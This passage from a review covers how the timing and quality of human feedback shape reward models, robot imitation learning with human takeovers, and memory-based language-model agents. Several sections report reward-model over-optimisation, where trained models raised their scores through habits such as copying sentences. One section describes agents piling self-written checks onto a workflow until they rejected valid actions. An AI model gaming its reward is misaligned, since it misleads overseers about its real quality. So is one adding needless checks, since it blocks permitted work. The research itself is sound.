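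In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) measured when a reward model begins to overrate the language model trained on its scores. They split a set of human comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained a language model to score well on one reward model and checked its answers with the other. The two agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used in training gave higher scores. The gap probably understates the overrating, because both reward models learned from the same kind of data and may have shared some errors.

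### The 2017 comparison

Christiano and colleagues compared feedback spread over training with feedback collected only at the start. For this test, they replaced people with a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true score, so human mistakes could not affect the result. They used 700 comparisons per robot task and about 5,500 per Atari game, and averaged several runs.

Even when feedback was given throughout training, more of it came near the start. In the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons were of behaviour from an untrained system, and the rate of new comparisons then fell as training went on. The aim was to have a reasonable reward model early and still correct it as the system reached new situations.

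The systems that received all their feedback at the start performed poorly. In Pong, a game like table tennis, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them. It played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

This may be because an untrained Pong player misses most balls, so its early clips would show many lost points and few winning shots. A reward model could learn from them that missing the ball is bad without learning that beating the opponent is good. Once the player could return the ball reliably, new comparisons could have taught the reward model the difference between returning the ball and winning the point.

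This is strong evidence against relying on feedback about an untrained system. But most language models can already write sensibly before people start comparing their answers, so the first comparisons may remain useful for longer.

### When feedback collected once was enough

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, tested this with human judges and the language model GPT-2. In one version, people judged only the original model's writing. In the other, they kept judging the model's writing as it trained, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times after its initial training.

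For two style tasks, the version given feedback throughout training and the version given it only at the start did about equally well. When each version had 5,000 comparisons, judges preferred the one with feedback only at the start 50% of the time for continuing a passage cheerfully and 48% for continuing it vividly. Ziegler and colleagues suggested that these tasks need little feedback because a language model can learn to recognise positive writing from very few examples.

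For summarising, by contrast, judges preferred the model with ongoing feedback to the one with feedback only at the start. When both had 60,000 labels, they preferred it for 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles. These margins are less certain than they look, because results seem to have varied considerably between training runs. On the Reddit posts, the model with 60,000 labels beat one with 30,000 only 40% of the time.

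Ziegler and colleagues also discouraged the system from moving far from the writing people had first judged. They trained it to maximise

$$R = r - \beta \log \frac{\pi}{\rho},$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $\pi$ and $\rho$ are the probabilities that the current and original models give to a piece of text, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Text that the current model is much more likely to produce than the original costs it points. A strong penalty keeps an old reward model usable for longer, but it also limits how much the system can change. The penalty does not explain why summarising benefited more from fresh feedback, because both kinds of task used it.

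Ongoing feedback also did not stop the summariser from copying whole sentences, which the judges rewarded. It copied them 71% of the time from Reddit posts and 98% of the time from news articles, possibly because judges found copied sentences easy to verify.

More recently, *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that fresh samples can even be worse than old ones. Three language models went through two rounds of training, each using either a fixed collection of answers from other models or fresh answers from the model in training. A program that predicts human preferences chose between answers, and the models learned directly from those choices, without a separate reward model.

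Fresh answers were much better for Llama-3. Its win rate against a set of reference answers rose from 25% to 45% after two rounds with fresh answers, but only to 28% with fixed ones. The win rate for Phi-2, a smaller model, went from 5.8% to 5.6% with fresh answers and to 6.4% with fixed ones. A third model, Zephyr, did better with fixed answers in the first round, reaching 21% compared with 14% with fresh ones. A second round with fresh answers then raised its win rate from 21% to 33%, while a second round with fixed answers raised it only to 24%.

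Sun and colleagues concluded that a model first needs varied examples and later benefits more from comparisons of its own best answers. If all of a weak model's answers are poor, choosing between them shows little about what a good answer looks like. In the Pong test, by contrast, the early samples came from the untrained player itself.

### Weekly updates in 2022

*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) says that most existing systems that learn from human feedback collect preferences only once. But commercial developers often repeat the process, and *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) gives Anthropic's Claude and Meta's LLaMA models as examples. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the process as a cycle in which developers keep updating both the preferences and the reward models.

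Bai and colleagues at Anthropic updated their models roughly once a week for about five weeks. Each time, they put their best language models into a chat interface, where paid workers compared pairs of responses. They added the new comparisons to the old ones, trained new reward models on the mixture, and used these to train new language models. The workers made 22,000 new comparisons in total.

The new comparisons were meant to add examples of very good responses, which the older data lacked. They were also harder to learn from, because good responses are difficult to tell apart. The final reward model predicted people's choices correctly 74% of the time on the oldest kind of data and 67% on the newest.

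To check that the improvement did not come only from more data, Bai and colleagues trained two language models on about 44,000 comparisons each. The first model's comparisons all involved responses from the original model. For the second model, a third of the comparisons involved responses from the original model, a third involved responses that an early reward model had picked as the best of several, and a third came from the weekly updates. People clearly preferred the second model.

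The result supports collecting feedback on better and more recent responses. It does not isolate the effect of weekly updates, which supplied only a third of the second model's data. Bai and colleagues also thought their workers had probably improved at the task, so the later comparisons may have been more reliable.

### Four rounds of feedback

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF and varied what each round inherited from the last. In each round, a large reward model stood in for human judges and supplied preferences on 1,000 instructions. The researchers could therefore measure how highly this model scored the trained system, as well as how highly the smaller reward model scored it.

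The best results came from keeping all the old comparisons but restarting the language model from its original state in every round. When each round continued from the previous round's model, the model over-optimised again in the second round and did not recover in the third or fourth. Better reward models could not easily undo behaviour it had already learned. NELL's reviewers had similarly rolled the system back and added new negative examples.

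Keeping every comparison also gave later reward models up to four times as much data, which by itself tends to reduce over-optimisation. But Wolf and colleagues also tested reward models trained only on the latest round's comparisons. These did substantially better in the fourth round than in the first even though they had no more data, so fresh samples must have helped.

Old comparisons may be more useful if training restarts. Christiano and colleagues trained their Atari reward models on only the latest 3,000 comparisons so that new ones would have enough influence, but their systems never restarted. A restarted system repeats its early behaviour, and the reward model may need the old comparisons to score it.

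Gains shrank with each round, and for most methods they had largely levelled off after three rounds. Some over-optimisation remained after four rounds, no matter what the researchers carried over between rounds. The language model had only 410 million parameters, so larger systems might need more or fewer rounds.

### Correcting known faults

Baldo and colleagues tried a more targeted correction. They listed the habits their counselling model had used to raise its score, such as asking several questions at once. They then expanded the original training data of roughly 30,000 comparisons with about 15,000 pairs of replies that penalised these habits, and retrained the reward model once.

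Over-optimisation returned when the researchers trained a counselling model with the new reward model. The counselling model's score on the outside test again rose and then fell, this time mostly because of different habits. The reward model's accuracy on ordinary test pairs had not revealed the problem, as it was 78.5% before retraining and 78.6% after.

This does not show that a second round of human feedback would have failed. The researchers chose the new pairs automatically, and the preferred reply in each pair had to score highly on the original reward model. Any undiscovered faults in that model could therefore have carried over into the new data.

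Correcting the system during training worked better. Every five training steps, a separate language model read 32 recent replies and could write a new penalty for a habit that the reward model seemed to score highly. After 200 steps with these penalties, the counselling model scored 3.80 on the outside test, slightly below its peak of 3.92. Without them, it scored 3.37.

### What the experiments imply about timing

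In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment that comes closest to comparing review intervals. They trained a language model with 9 billion parameters on simulated human choices. One version received all its feedback at the start. Another had its feedback refreshed after every 25,600 choices, keeping the old data but restarting both the reward model and the language model, which would mean about eight rounds over 200,000 choices. Two others had both models updated after every 64 choices.

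All three versions with repeated feedback did much better than the one-off version. The best of them needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match what one-off feedback achieved with 200,000. But this version updated after every 64 choices and also selected the pairs of answers it expected to learn most from, so the tenfold reduction does not measure the effect of timing alone.

Asghari and colleagues wrote that shorter intervals bring larger gains and require more computing, but they tested only one interval for the version that restarts its models. In their tests, earlier methods that update continuously improved for a while and then collapsed, and the researchers had to change the training formula to prevent this.

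*B-Pref* (2021) tested the timing of feedback more directly, using simulated robots and a simulated teacher that made no mistakes. Each system received the same total number of comparisons, either spread evenly, concentrated early or concentrated late. In most tasks, the schedule made little difference. Feedback continued during training under all three schedules, so this finding is compatible with the poor results Christiano and colleagues got from collecting it only at the start.

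*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) ran two rounds of human feedback on a virtual tower-building task but left open how best to alternate training and feedback. When the feedback comes from real people, its timing also affects how well developers can check it. Ziegler and colleagues found that by the time they identified an unreliable worker, the reward model might already have learned from that person's choices. They decided to collect future feedback in separate batches so they could check each one before training on it.

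## Robots corrected by people who take over

People who take over from a robot correct it while it is acting, whereas in the preference experiments they judged behaviour afterwards. Taking over happens when the robot has trouble, so the corrections supply training examples from those situations. How much they help depends on when people take over and how good their corrections are.

Most of the robots described here begin with imitation learning. A person performs a task by remote control, often a few dozen times, and a program called a policy learns to choose the action the person chose in each situation.

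### How a 1% error rate grows

Demonstrations mostly show situations that a competent person gets into. If a robot grips a mug slightly off-centre, the mug may tilt in a way that no demonstration shows. The policy's next action is then more likely to be wrong, which can lead to an even less familiar situation. Unlike NELL's errors, which compounded when it retrained on them, a robot's errors can compound within a single attempt, because each action changes the situation it faces next.

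Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of these errors can grow with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the limit as

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon.$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the policy's expected total cost over $T$ steps, $J(\pi^*)$ is the expert's, and $\epsilon$ is the policy's error rate in situations the expert would reach. Each step costs between 0 and 1. One factor of $T$ arises because the policy has $T$ chances to make an error, and the other because one error can raise the cost of every remaining step.

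With an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, $T^2\epsilon$ is 100. That is also the highest possible total loss over 100 steps, so the formula doesn't rule out a robot that fails from beginning to end. The formula gives a worst-case limit, and a typical robot would do better.

Suppose a robot has a 1% chance of making an error at each step, and the first error ruins every step from then on. In a 100-step task, the robot has a 63% chance of making at least one error, and on average 37 steps go wrong. A 10-step task averages about half a bad step, so a task ten times as long has about 70 times as many bad steps. If each error affected only its own step, the 100-step task would average one bad step.

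### Collecting corrections in the robot's own situations

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. An expert demonstrates the task, and a policy trains on the demonstrations. The policy then attempts the task, and the expert supplies the action they would have chosen in each situation it reached. The developers add these actions to the earlier data, train a new policy on all of it, and repeat the cycle. They keep the policy that performs best in validation.

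The limit on expected cost then becomes

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon_N + O(1),$$

where $\epsilon_N$ is the lowest error rate that any one policy could achieve across the situations met during training, and $O(1)$ is a constant that does not grow with the task. The quantity $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert handles everything afterwards. Suppose that an expert can always recover at a cost of no more than 5. With a 1% error rate and 100 steps, the errors add at most 5, plus the constant. Doubling the task's length doubles that 5 to 10, whereas the original limit would quadruple.

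For this guarantee to help, the expert must be able to recover quickly from the robot's mistakes. If the robot drops a glass and nobody can repair it, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the limit is no better than before. The policy must also imitate the expert in a wider range of situations, so its error rate may exceed the 1% it achieved on demonstrations alone. The number of rounds must grow roughly in proportion to $uT$, and the simplest version of the proof assumes unlimited data in each round.

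DAgger also requires the expert to give an answer for every situation, which is a lot of work. Many newer systems record corrections only while a person is in control. A widely used version, HG-DAgger, trains the robot to copy what the person did during a takeover. The original proof does not automatically cover this shortcut, because the person gives no answers for situations in which they leave the robot in control.

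### Who decides when to take over

A person who decides when to intervene has to watch the robot all the time, so each robot usually needs its own supervisor. One person can look after several robots if the robots detect trouble and signal for help, but a robot may signal too late or not at all.

In *ARMADA*, Yu, Lv and colleagues (2025) built a system that detects when a robot needs help and calls a human operator. As the robot works, a detector measures the distance between the attempt so far and the closest demonstration. When that distance exceeds a limit calculated from successful attempts, the robot joins a queue for the next free operator. It can also return to a pose from before the trouble began while a person puts the objects back in place. The operator then takes control from there.

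Yu and colleagues tested ARMADA on four tasks, including hanging a mug on a holder and folding a towel. They started with 50 demonstrations per task and ran three rounds of attempts, retraining the policy after each of the first two. They compared it with Sirius, a system that requires full-time supervision and gives human interventions extra weight in training. The human intervention rate fell by 23.3 percentage points with ARMADA and by 8.8 with Sirius. ARMADA's success rate rose by 25.9 points, more than four times as much as Sirius's.

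Who started the interventions only partly explains the difference. Returning to an earlier pose made ARMADA need more human help in the first round, so its intervention rate had further to fall. This step also produced better training examples. A mug that has fallen on its side is hard even for a human operator to hang, so an intervention that begins there may teach the robot little. When Yu and colleagues removed the return to an earlier pose, success improved noticeably less.

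The detector averaged nearly 95% accuracy over the four tasks, but it did worse in a separate comparison on mug hanging. There it caught 78% of failed attempts and raised an alarm in 18% of successful ones. Some false alarms occurred because the robot took unusually long to grasp the mug. Some correct alarms came well after the failure had begun.

Tang and Zhi (2026), in *AutoIntervene*, compared the two arrangements more directly. Their two-armed robot performed seven tasks, such as packing a box and sorting wooden plants. In one version, the operator decided when to take control and when to return it. In the other, a program made both decisions by comparing the camera images and the robot's planned movements with successful examples. Both versions learned from interventions in the same way.

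Each task began with 30 training demonstrations. In each round, the researchers kept the interventions from five successful attempts and retrained the policy. They then measured success over 25 attempts per task without human help.

| Training | Mean success | Extra time under human control, per task |
|---|---|---|
| Initial demonstrations only | 30.9% | none |
| Ten more full demonstrations | 56.0% | 466 seconds |
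| Operator decides, one round | 45.7% | 78 seconds |
| Operator decides, two rounds | 68.6% | 180 seconds |
| Program decides, one round | 59.4% | 66 seconds |
| Program decides, two rounds | 80.0% | 123 seconds |

The program's version gained 49.1 percentage points over the initial policy, and the operator's version gained 37.7. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on interventions of either kind, and automatic switching added the other 11.4 points. The operator's version did slightly better on two of the seven tasks.

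Tang and Zhi suggested that operators returned control too late. The operators' recordings would then include movements the robot could already perform, so a smaller share of the training data would address its problems. Tang and Zhi did not test this explanation separately.

The times in the table leave out the time people spent watching. An operator who decides when to intervene must watch every attempt, while one who waits for an alarm only has to be available. Alarms therefore probably reduced the attention required by more than the third or so that they cut from control time.

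That saving depends on the detector. Tang and Zhi also tested theirs on opening a box, with ten attempts in which they moved the box by 5 centimetres and ten normal ones. It correctly called for help every time the box moved and never in the normal attempts. Two older detectors adapted to the same robot raised false alarms in 80% and 90% of the normal attempts. With that many unnecessary requests, an operator might as well watch continuously. The new detector's perfect score is also uncertain, because a detector that raises false alarms in a quarter of normal attempts would still have about a 6% chance of raising none in ten.

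### What a falling intervention rate means

*UniIntervene* (2026) defines the intervention rate as the share of a robot's steps that a human controls. In tests on five robot-arm tasks, its method needed 57% less intervention than HIL-SERL, an earlier method that also learns from takeovers, and raised average success by 8.6%.

One person can supervise more robots when each robot needs help less often. If each robot needs a person for a quarter of its steps, one person can serve at most four robots. At 10%, the maximum is ten. The practical number is lower because two robots may need help at once.

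The rate can also fall when a robot has not improved. A supervisor intervenes less often when tired or overconfident, or when the detector has become less sensitive and sends fewer requests. Developers therefore also need to measure how often the robot succeeds without help (its new-output accuracy), as Tang and Zhi did.

Some failures may persist no matter how many corrections people give. After retraining, ARMADA's robots still misjudged how a mug was turned or how deeply the gripper held a cup. Yu and colleagues attributed these failures to the robots' perception, which examples of better movements could not fully correct.

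Running several robots at once produces corrections faster. When three ARMADA robots folded towels in different surroundings for 20 minutes, the operator provided more than twice as much intervention data as with one robot. *Learning While Deploying* (2026) describes 16 two-armed robots that worked on eight tasks, including restocking groceries and making tea. Their attempts and the human interventions trained one shared policy, and each robot received an updated version every 50 training steps. A correction to one robot, good or bad, could therefore soon affect the other 15.

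*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) used 96 robots and no corrective actions. People recorded the outcome of each attempt and reset the scene, and the policy learned from the robots' own actions. This requires less skill from each person, but the robots have to discover successful movements on their own.

### What eight supervisors did

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) examines how people decide to intervene and how good their corrections are. Eight people with experience of remote-controlled robots supervised a simulated arm while it learned three tasks. The 24 training runs produced about 200,000 steps, of which people controlled about 40,000. The researchers also trained a reference policy for each task and used it to estimate how close each situation was to success and how much each action helped.

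People tended to take over when the robot's progress over the preceding steps had stalled or reversed. By the reference policy's estimates, the robot's individual actions were about as good just before a takeover as at other times.

When a program used stalled progress to predict takeovers, 17.5% of the moments it flagged were real takeovers, compared with 8.4% for random guesses made at the same overall rate. Stalled progress therefore explains part of people's timing, but the exact moment of a takeover is still hard to predict.

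The corrections were often poor. The person's action was better than the robot's in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. In 30.1% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from its goal than when the person stepped in. After an average correction, finishing the task would take 3.2 times as many steps as after the best action, compared with 1.9 times for actions in ordinary demonstrations.

Some of the remaining 30% to 48% of corrections may not have been mistakes. A person who started to grasp an object from the left could score badly, even with a workable plan, if the reference policy grasped it from the right. Participants also had to judge depth from two camera views and steer the arm with a hand-held controller that could not rotate the gripper. Correcting a real robot at close range may be easier.

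Even so, the study casts doubt on training robots to copy every correction. DAgger's guarantee compares the robot with its supervisor, so a robot could imitate the supervisor almost perfectly and still move away from the goal whenever the supervisor would.

### Training on imperfect corrections

Discarding corrections that did not lead to success can reduce the harm. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Human-in-the-loop Online Rejection Sampling for Robotic Manipulation*, kept only successful attempts, including those in which a person had intervened. In their hardest task, a robot had to pick up a thin moisturizer container and insert it into a base. After an hour and a half of training, it succeeded in eight of ten trials. Without human corrections, it never succeeded.

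The filter works well only if attempts are accurately labelled as successes or failures. When Lu and colleagues used a trained program instead of people to label them, the success rate fell to 60%, mainly because the program counted some failures as successes. The filter also keeps or discards whole attempts, so a clumsy correction stays in the training data if the robot eventually succeeds.

Teegavarapu and colleagues treated corrections as suggestions. Their robot received a small bonus for actions that a person had taken, so it tried similar ones, but it also learned from whether the task succeeded. As people intervened less often, the bonus had less influence, and the robot could settle on a better method than its supervisor's.

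A simple bonus can lead the robot to value getting stuck. The robot estimates the value of a situation partly from what usually follows it, and getting stuck can lead to a takeover, which earns the bonus. In a small navigation example, a program trained this way stopped making progress towards its goal. The researchers prevented this by keeping two estimates of value. One included the bonus for the corrected action. The other counted only success at the task, and the program used it to value everything that followed the action.

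On a real two-armed robot, the bonus method succeeded in 50% of attempts to put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket, while a method that combined copying with trial and error never succeeded. Training required 17 takeovers instead of 36. In tests with simulated supervisors, the bonus method had its clearest advantage when the supervisors' corrections were poor. Simple copying was competitive when the supervisors were perfect.

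Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, tried to improve corrections by showing people an error before it happened. The operator wore a headset that displayed the robot's planned path for the next second and a half and could take over if the path looked wrong. Corrections that begin after an error contain recovery movements, such as backing away to grasp again, and robots can learn to make these movements when nothing has gone wrong. Robots trained on corrections that began before the error made these unneeded movements about a tenth as often.

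The best time to intervene depends on how the robot will use the correction. Jiang and colleagues tested four tasks with few demonstrations. When the robot simply copied the corrections, early ones did not consistently raise success, averaging 40% against 37% for ordinary ones. Early corrections helped more when the robot learned to prefer each correction to the path it had planned, giving 54% success against 31%. A mixture of both kinds was best for copying, at 52%, but gave only 12% with the preference method.

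### How earlier corrections affect later ones

When several people take turns correcting a robot, each supervises a robot that the others have already changed. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *Who Taught the Robot That?*, measured this effect in simulations that used programs in place of people. This let them repeat the whole series of corrections with one user left out, which would be impractical with real people.

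In one task, a robot carried an object through one of two gaps in a wall. Three simulated users had different preferences about the gap, the place to put the object and the speed. Each supervised four sessions of ten attempts, and the robot retrained after every session. If one user taught it to use the lower gap, a later user who preferred the upper gap had to correct a robot already heading for the lower one.

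Removing a user changed why and where the others intervened, but not how much they corrected. The mix of reasons, such as the wrong gap or excessive speed, shifted by about 5.5 percentage points more than random variation would explain. This shift was small when users took full control. The difference in where they intervened disappeared when each user completed all four sessions in a row.

Earlier users' influence mattered more when new users only nudged the robot. If a nudge moves an action 30% of the way towards the user's choice, the other 70% is the robot's own action, which reflects what earlier users taught it. Training on the blended action then reinforces some of that teaching, even if the new user disagrees with it.

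This makes a bad supervisor's influence harder to remove. When users had taken full control, Pathak and Krishna could remove it by restoring the policy from before the unwanted user's first session and repeating everyone else's sessions in order. The resulting robot differed from one never corrected by that user by no more than random variation in training would produce. Unlike NELL's rollbacks, this method kept the good corrections that came later. Deleting the user's data and retraining on a mixture of the rest worked less well, mainly because it lost the order of the sessions. For nudges of moderate strength, none of the methods they tested fully removed the user's influence.

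The simulated users were perfectly consistent and the policies were small, so the effects could differ with real people and larger robots. Even in this simple setting, later corrections did not always erase earlier ones. One unwanted user made the robot choose a particular gap 66 percentage points more often than it otherwise would have. After eight rounds in which all the remaining users opposed that choice, the difference was still 10 points, because each retraining reused some of the old corrections. When Pathak and Krishna deleted those corrections before the eight rounds, the difference fell to 1 point.

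## Language-model agents that store their own lessons

The robots described above learn from a correction when developers retrain them on it, but many language-model agents learn without retraining. During a task, the agent's model chooses an action, such as a web search, reads the result and then chooses the next action. The model itself does not change, but the agent saves text about past tasks and reads some of it before starting a new one.

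People can read, edit or delete the stored lessons, so a wrong lesson is easier to find than a fault in a robot's policy. It may be no easier to remove, though, because the agent keeps writing new lessons from a history that the wrong one influenced.

### How stored text changes an agent's actions

After each task, the agent saves a record of the request, its actions and their results. When a new request arrives, a program finds the most similar past requests and copies their records into the model's prompt, the text the model reads before it acts. The model uses these records as examples.

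Records are long and full of details that matter to only one task, so many agents also have the model draw general lessons from them. These lessons are either short rules or "skills", which are longer instructions that may include code. A rule is easier to reuse than a record, but the model has to guess how widely it applies.

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* that the more a new request resembled one in an agent's memory, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output, whether or not that output was right. If the agent copies a mistake and saves the result, it has two bad examples to draw on in later tasks.

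The study tested four ways of adding to the memory of three agents. One agent answered questions about health records, another planned a car's path, and the third identified attacks on a network. Each started with 100 or 180 records in memory and worked through between 1,200 and 2,392 tasks.

| What the agent added to its memory | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
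| Every result | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Results that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Only correct results | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

The percentages are the share of tasks each agent got right. Saving everything made the first two agents worse than saving nothing. For the last row, Xiong and colleagues simulated human review by comparing each result with the known answer, which is like a reviewer who checks every task and never makes a mistake.

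A memory can be useful even when much of it is wrong. On the health records, the language model approved about 1,780 results, but the agent had answered only about 750 questions correctly, so at least 58% of the approved results must have been wrong. The agent still did almost twice as well as with its original memory. On the driving task, however, the agent did worse with the same kind of screening than with nothing added to its memory.

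Correct records can also mislead, as the entry for chicken did in the study of web pairs. A record may resemble the new request but be a poor example for it. Xiong and colleagues dealt with this by deleting records that the agent rarely retrieved or that had not helped when retrieved. Deleting these records and saving new ones selectively raised performance by an average of 10 percentage points over saving everything.

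### How a wrong rule outlives its deletion

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe how an error can return after someone deletes the rule that contained it. They call this error reproduction.

Suppose a shopping agent succeeds once by buying the first search result and stores the rule "buy the first result". Following this rule, it buys several more products without comparing them, and some happen to be right. It saves a record of each purchase. Later, its language model reads these records for lessons, concludes that buying quickly from the top of the list works well, and stores this as a new rule. This can happen even if the model doesn't see the first rule, because the records show the behaviour that rule caused.

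If a person now deletes the first rule, the second rule and all the records remain. The agent can still follow the second rule and draw a third from the records. A rollback like NELL's, to a point before the first rule, would remove the second rule and the records too. To delete more selectively, developers would need a log of which rules were in the prompt during each task, so they could trace the later rules that came from those tasks.

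Wang and colleagues divide the process into three probabilities. When the model writes a new rule, let $q$ be the chance that it is reading records from tasks in which a faulty rule was in the prompt. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that the new rule is then faulty too, and $\eta$ the chance that the system stores it. The probability that all three happen is

$$q \times \alpha \times \eta.$$

For example, with values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, 18% of new rules would be faulty, have a faulty ancestor and be stored. A reviewer who rejected three quarters of the faulty rules that would otherwise be stored would reduce this to 4.5%. Removing the affected records would lower $q$ instead. The formula covers only one new rule at a time, so it doesn't imply that errors must multiply.

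The direct evidence for error reproduction is weak. Wang and colleagues flagged a rule as harmful if the agent's success rate was at least five percentage points lower on tasks where it retrieved the rule than on other tasks. In most of the six settings they examined, rules with a flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged themselves. But an agent may retrieve certain rules mainly on difficult tasks, which would make both a rule and its descendants look harmful.

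### Ten rounds with and without stored rules

In their main experiment, Wang and colleagues measured how stored rules affected success on new tasks. They used three open language models and three sets of simulated tasks: household chores, online shopping and school science experiments. In each of ten rounds, the agent attempted 50 training tasks and updated its memory. The researchers then froze the memory and tested the agent on separate tasks, so the results measure new-output accuracy.

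The table shows success after the tenth round on the ScienceWorld set of science tasks, and the average over all nine combinations of model and task set.

| What the agent kept | Llama-4-Scout, science | Qwen3-Coder-Next, science | Gemma-4, science | Average of all nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 9.4% | 27.2% | 44.2% | 40.6% |
| Records | 20.0% | 43.8% | 51.7% | 53.5% |
| Rules | 18.9% | 34.0% | 46.7% | 49.0% |
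| Records and rules | 7.2% | 36.3% | 56.3% | 49.3% |
| Records, with temporary rules | 30.6% | 52.6% | 54.1% | 59.9% |

Agents that kept both records and rules did better than agents without memory in eight of the nine combinations. The exception was Llama-4-Scout on the science tasks, which succeeded in 7.2% of attempts with both and 9.4% without memory. That difference is about four attempts out of 180, too few to show that memory did harm. There is stronger evidence that adding rules to the records did harm, because it cut Llama's success rate from 20.0% to 7.2%.

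On the same tasks, Gemma-4 did best with both records and rules, succeeding 56.3% of the time, compared with 51.7% with records alone and 44.2% without memory. Without memory, it was the strongest of the three models, so it may have written better rules or been better at ignoring bad ones. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

A clearer case of harm came from ExpeL, an older method that stores lessons from past successes and failures. Llama-4-Scout completed 7.2% of the household tasks with ExpeL and 29.3% with no memory. But the same method raised Qwen3-Coder-Next's completion rate from 70.4% to 88.0%.

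The last row of the table is Wang and colleagues' own method. For each task, the agent retrieves past records and may have the model write guidance from them, but it discards the guidance when the task ends. The researchers also tested a version that saved the guidance for later tasks, which lowered success in all four settings. The largest drop was for Llama on the household tasks, from 54.7% to 26.7%, and the smallest was for Qwen on the same tasks, from 96.0% to 92.7%.

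This is good evidence that storing rules hurt these agents, but not that it did so by reproducing errors. A rule that suited one task may have been wrong for the next, or stored rules may have taken up prompt space that would have been better used for records. Errors can also return when rules are temporary, because the records still show what the agent did while following them.

Deleting weak rules did not reliably help. The researchers adapted a method called AutoRefine. Every two rounds, it removed the lowest-scoring fifth of the rules that the agent had used at least three times. A rule's score depended on how often the agent used it and how often the agent then succeeded. In six comparisons with an agent that kept all its rules, AutoRefine did better once, equally well once and worse four times. AutoRefine also retrieves and writes rules differently, so the pruning may not have caused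 the worse results.

### Repairs that cost an agent earlier abilities

An agent can also get worse even when none of its changes is a mistake in itself. In *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied agents that rewrote their own workflows, the sequences of steps and instructions they follow. The agents handled simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company.

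The researchers built a workflow from simple tasks and then had the system improve it on complex ones. After each set of failures, a language model rewrote the workflow to prevent similar ones. In one version of the system, the model could rewrite the workflow freely, while in the other it had to keep to a description of what had made the original workflow succeed, including its goals and the form of its outputs.

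When GPT-5.1 did the rewriting, the free version ended with 41.8% success on the simple tasks and the restricted version with 52.8%. The restricted version also did better on the complex tasks, with 33.4% against 23.9%, so the restriction didn't reduce learning. These figures compare two ways of updating a workflow, so they don't show how much ability either version lost relative to its starting point.

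Yu and colleagues traced the difference to extra checks. When a complex task failed because an early step produced badly formatted text, for example, the model would add a step to check the format. Each check made sense for the failure that prompted it, but together they made the workflow reject valid actions that were slightly unusual and stop early on tasks it could have finished. A person who reviewed the checks one at a time might well have approved them all.

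### An expert who approves every rule

*Agent Gym*, a framework from Google Cloud, requires a person to approve each new rule before it takes effect. Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) demonstrate it on an agent that processes invoices. The rules correct the agent's output without changing the agent itself, and the system keeps both the original and corrected versions.

Suppose the agent rejects an invoice because a form is missing, but this supplier doesn't need the form. An expert in the subject explains the mistake in ordinary language, and a language model turns the explanation into a rule with exact conditions. A program then tests the rule in three ways:

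- It checks that the rule has the correct format.
- It checks that the rule applies to the invoice in question. If not, the model broadens the conditions.
- It applies the conditions to a sample of other invoices. If the rule would affect any that it shouldn't, the model narrows the conditions, for example by adding the supplier's name.

The program repeats these tests up to three times. If the rule still affects other invoices, the expert sees a warning and decides what to do. The system saves a copy of all existing rules before it adds a new one, which allows a rollback.

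This design resembles ripple-down rules, in which a pathologist's correction also applies only in a limited context. It also removes one way for errors to spread, because a faulty correction does not change how the agent handles the next invoice. However, an agent with a general fault may need many narrow rules to correct it.

Omran and colleagues describe software tests and features of the design, but they don't measure accuracy. They don't report how many invoices the agent got right before and after experts added rules, or how many bad rules the experts approved. They write that the tests guarantee a rule's correctness, but the tests only check the rule's format and show which of the sampled invoices it would affect, so whether the correction is right depends on the expert.

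### Three sentences of feedback

In *RuleChef*, Kovács, Verdha and Recski (2026) measured how human feedback affects written rules. Their system has a language model write text-matching patterns, which then run without the model. In the main test, the patterns found personal information in court decisions so that it could be removed. The researchers scored them with F1, which combines precision and recall.

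After reading the rules, people wrote one sentence of feedback on each of three. The rule for quantities, for example, also matched case numbers such as 1432/03, so the feedback told the model never to treat numbers in that form as quantities. Revising the rules took 92 seconds and two calls to the model, not counting the time people spent reading them.

| Type of information | Feedback given | F1 before | F1 after |
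|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities | Yes | 5.7 | 35.6 |
| Codes, such as case numbers | Yes | 45.4 | 48.8 |
| People's names | Yes | 53.4 | 54.0 |
| Dates and times | No | 85.1 | 85.1 |
| Nationality, profession and similar traits | No | 40.4 | 37.7 |

Only the change for quantities is clearly larger than chance variation. Kovács and colleagues ran the repair once, and their results vary by about three points between runs even for types with a regular format. The small gains for codes and names, and the loss for traits that received no feedback, could be noise.

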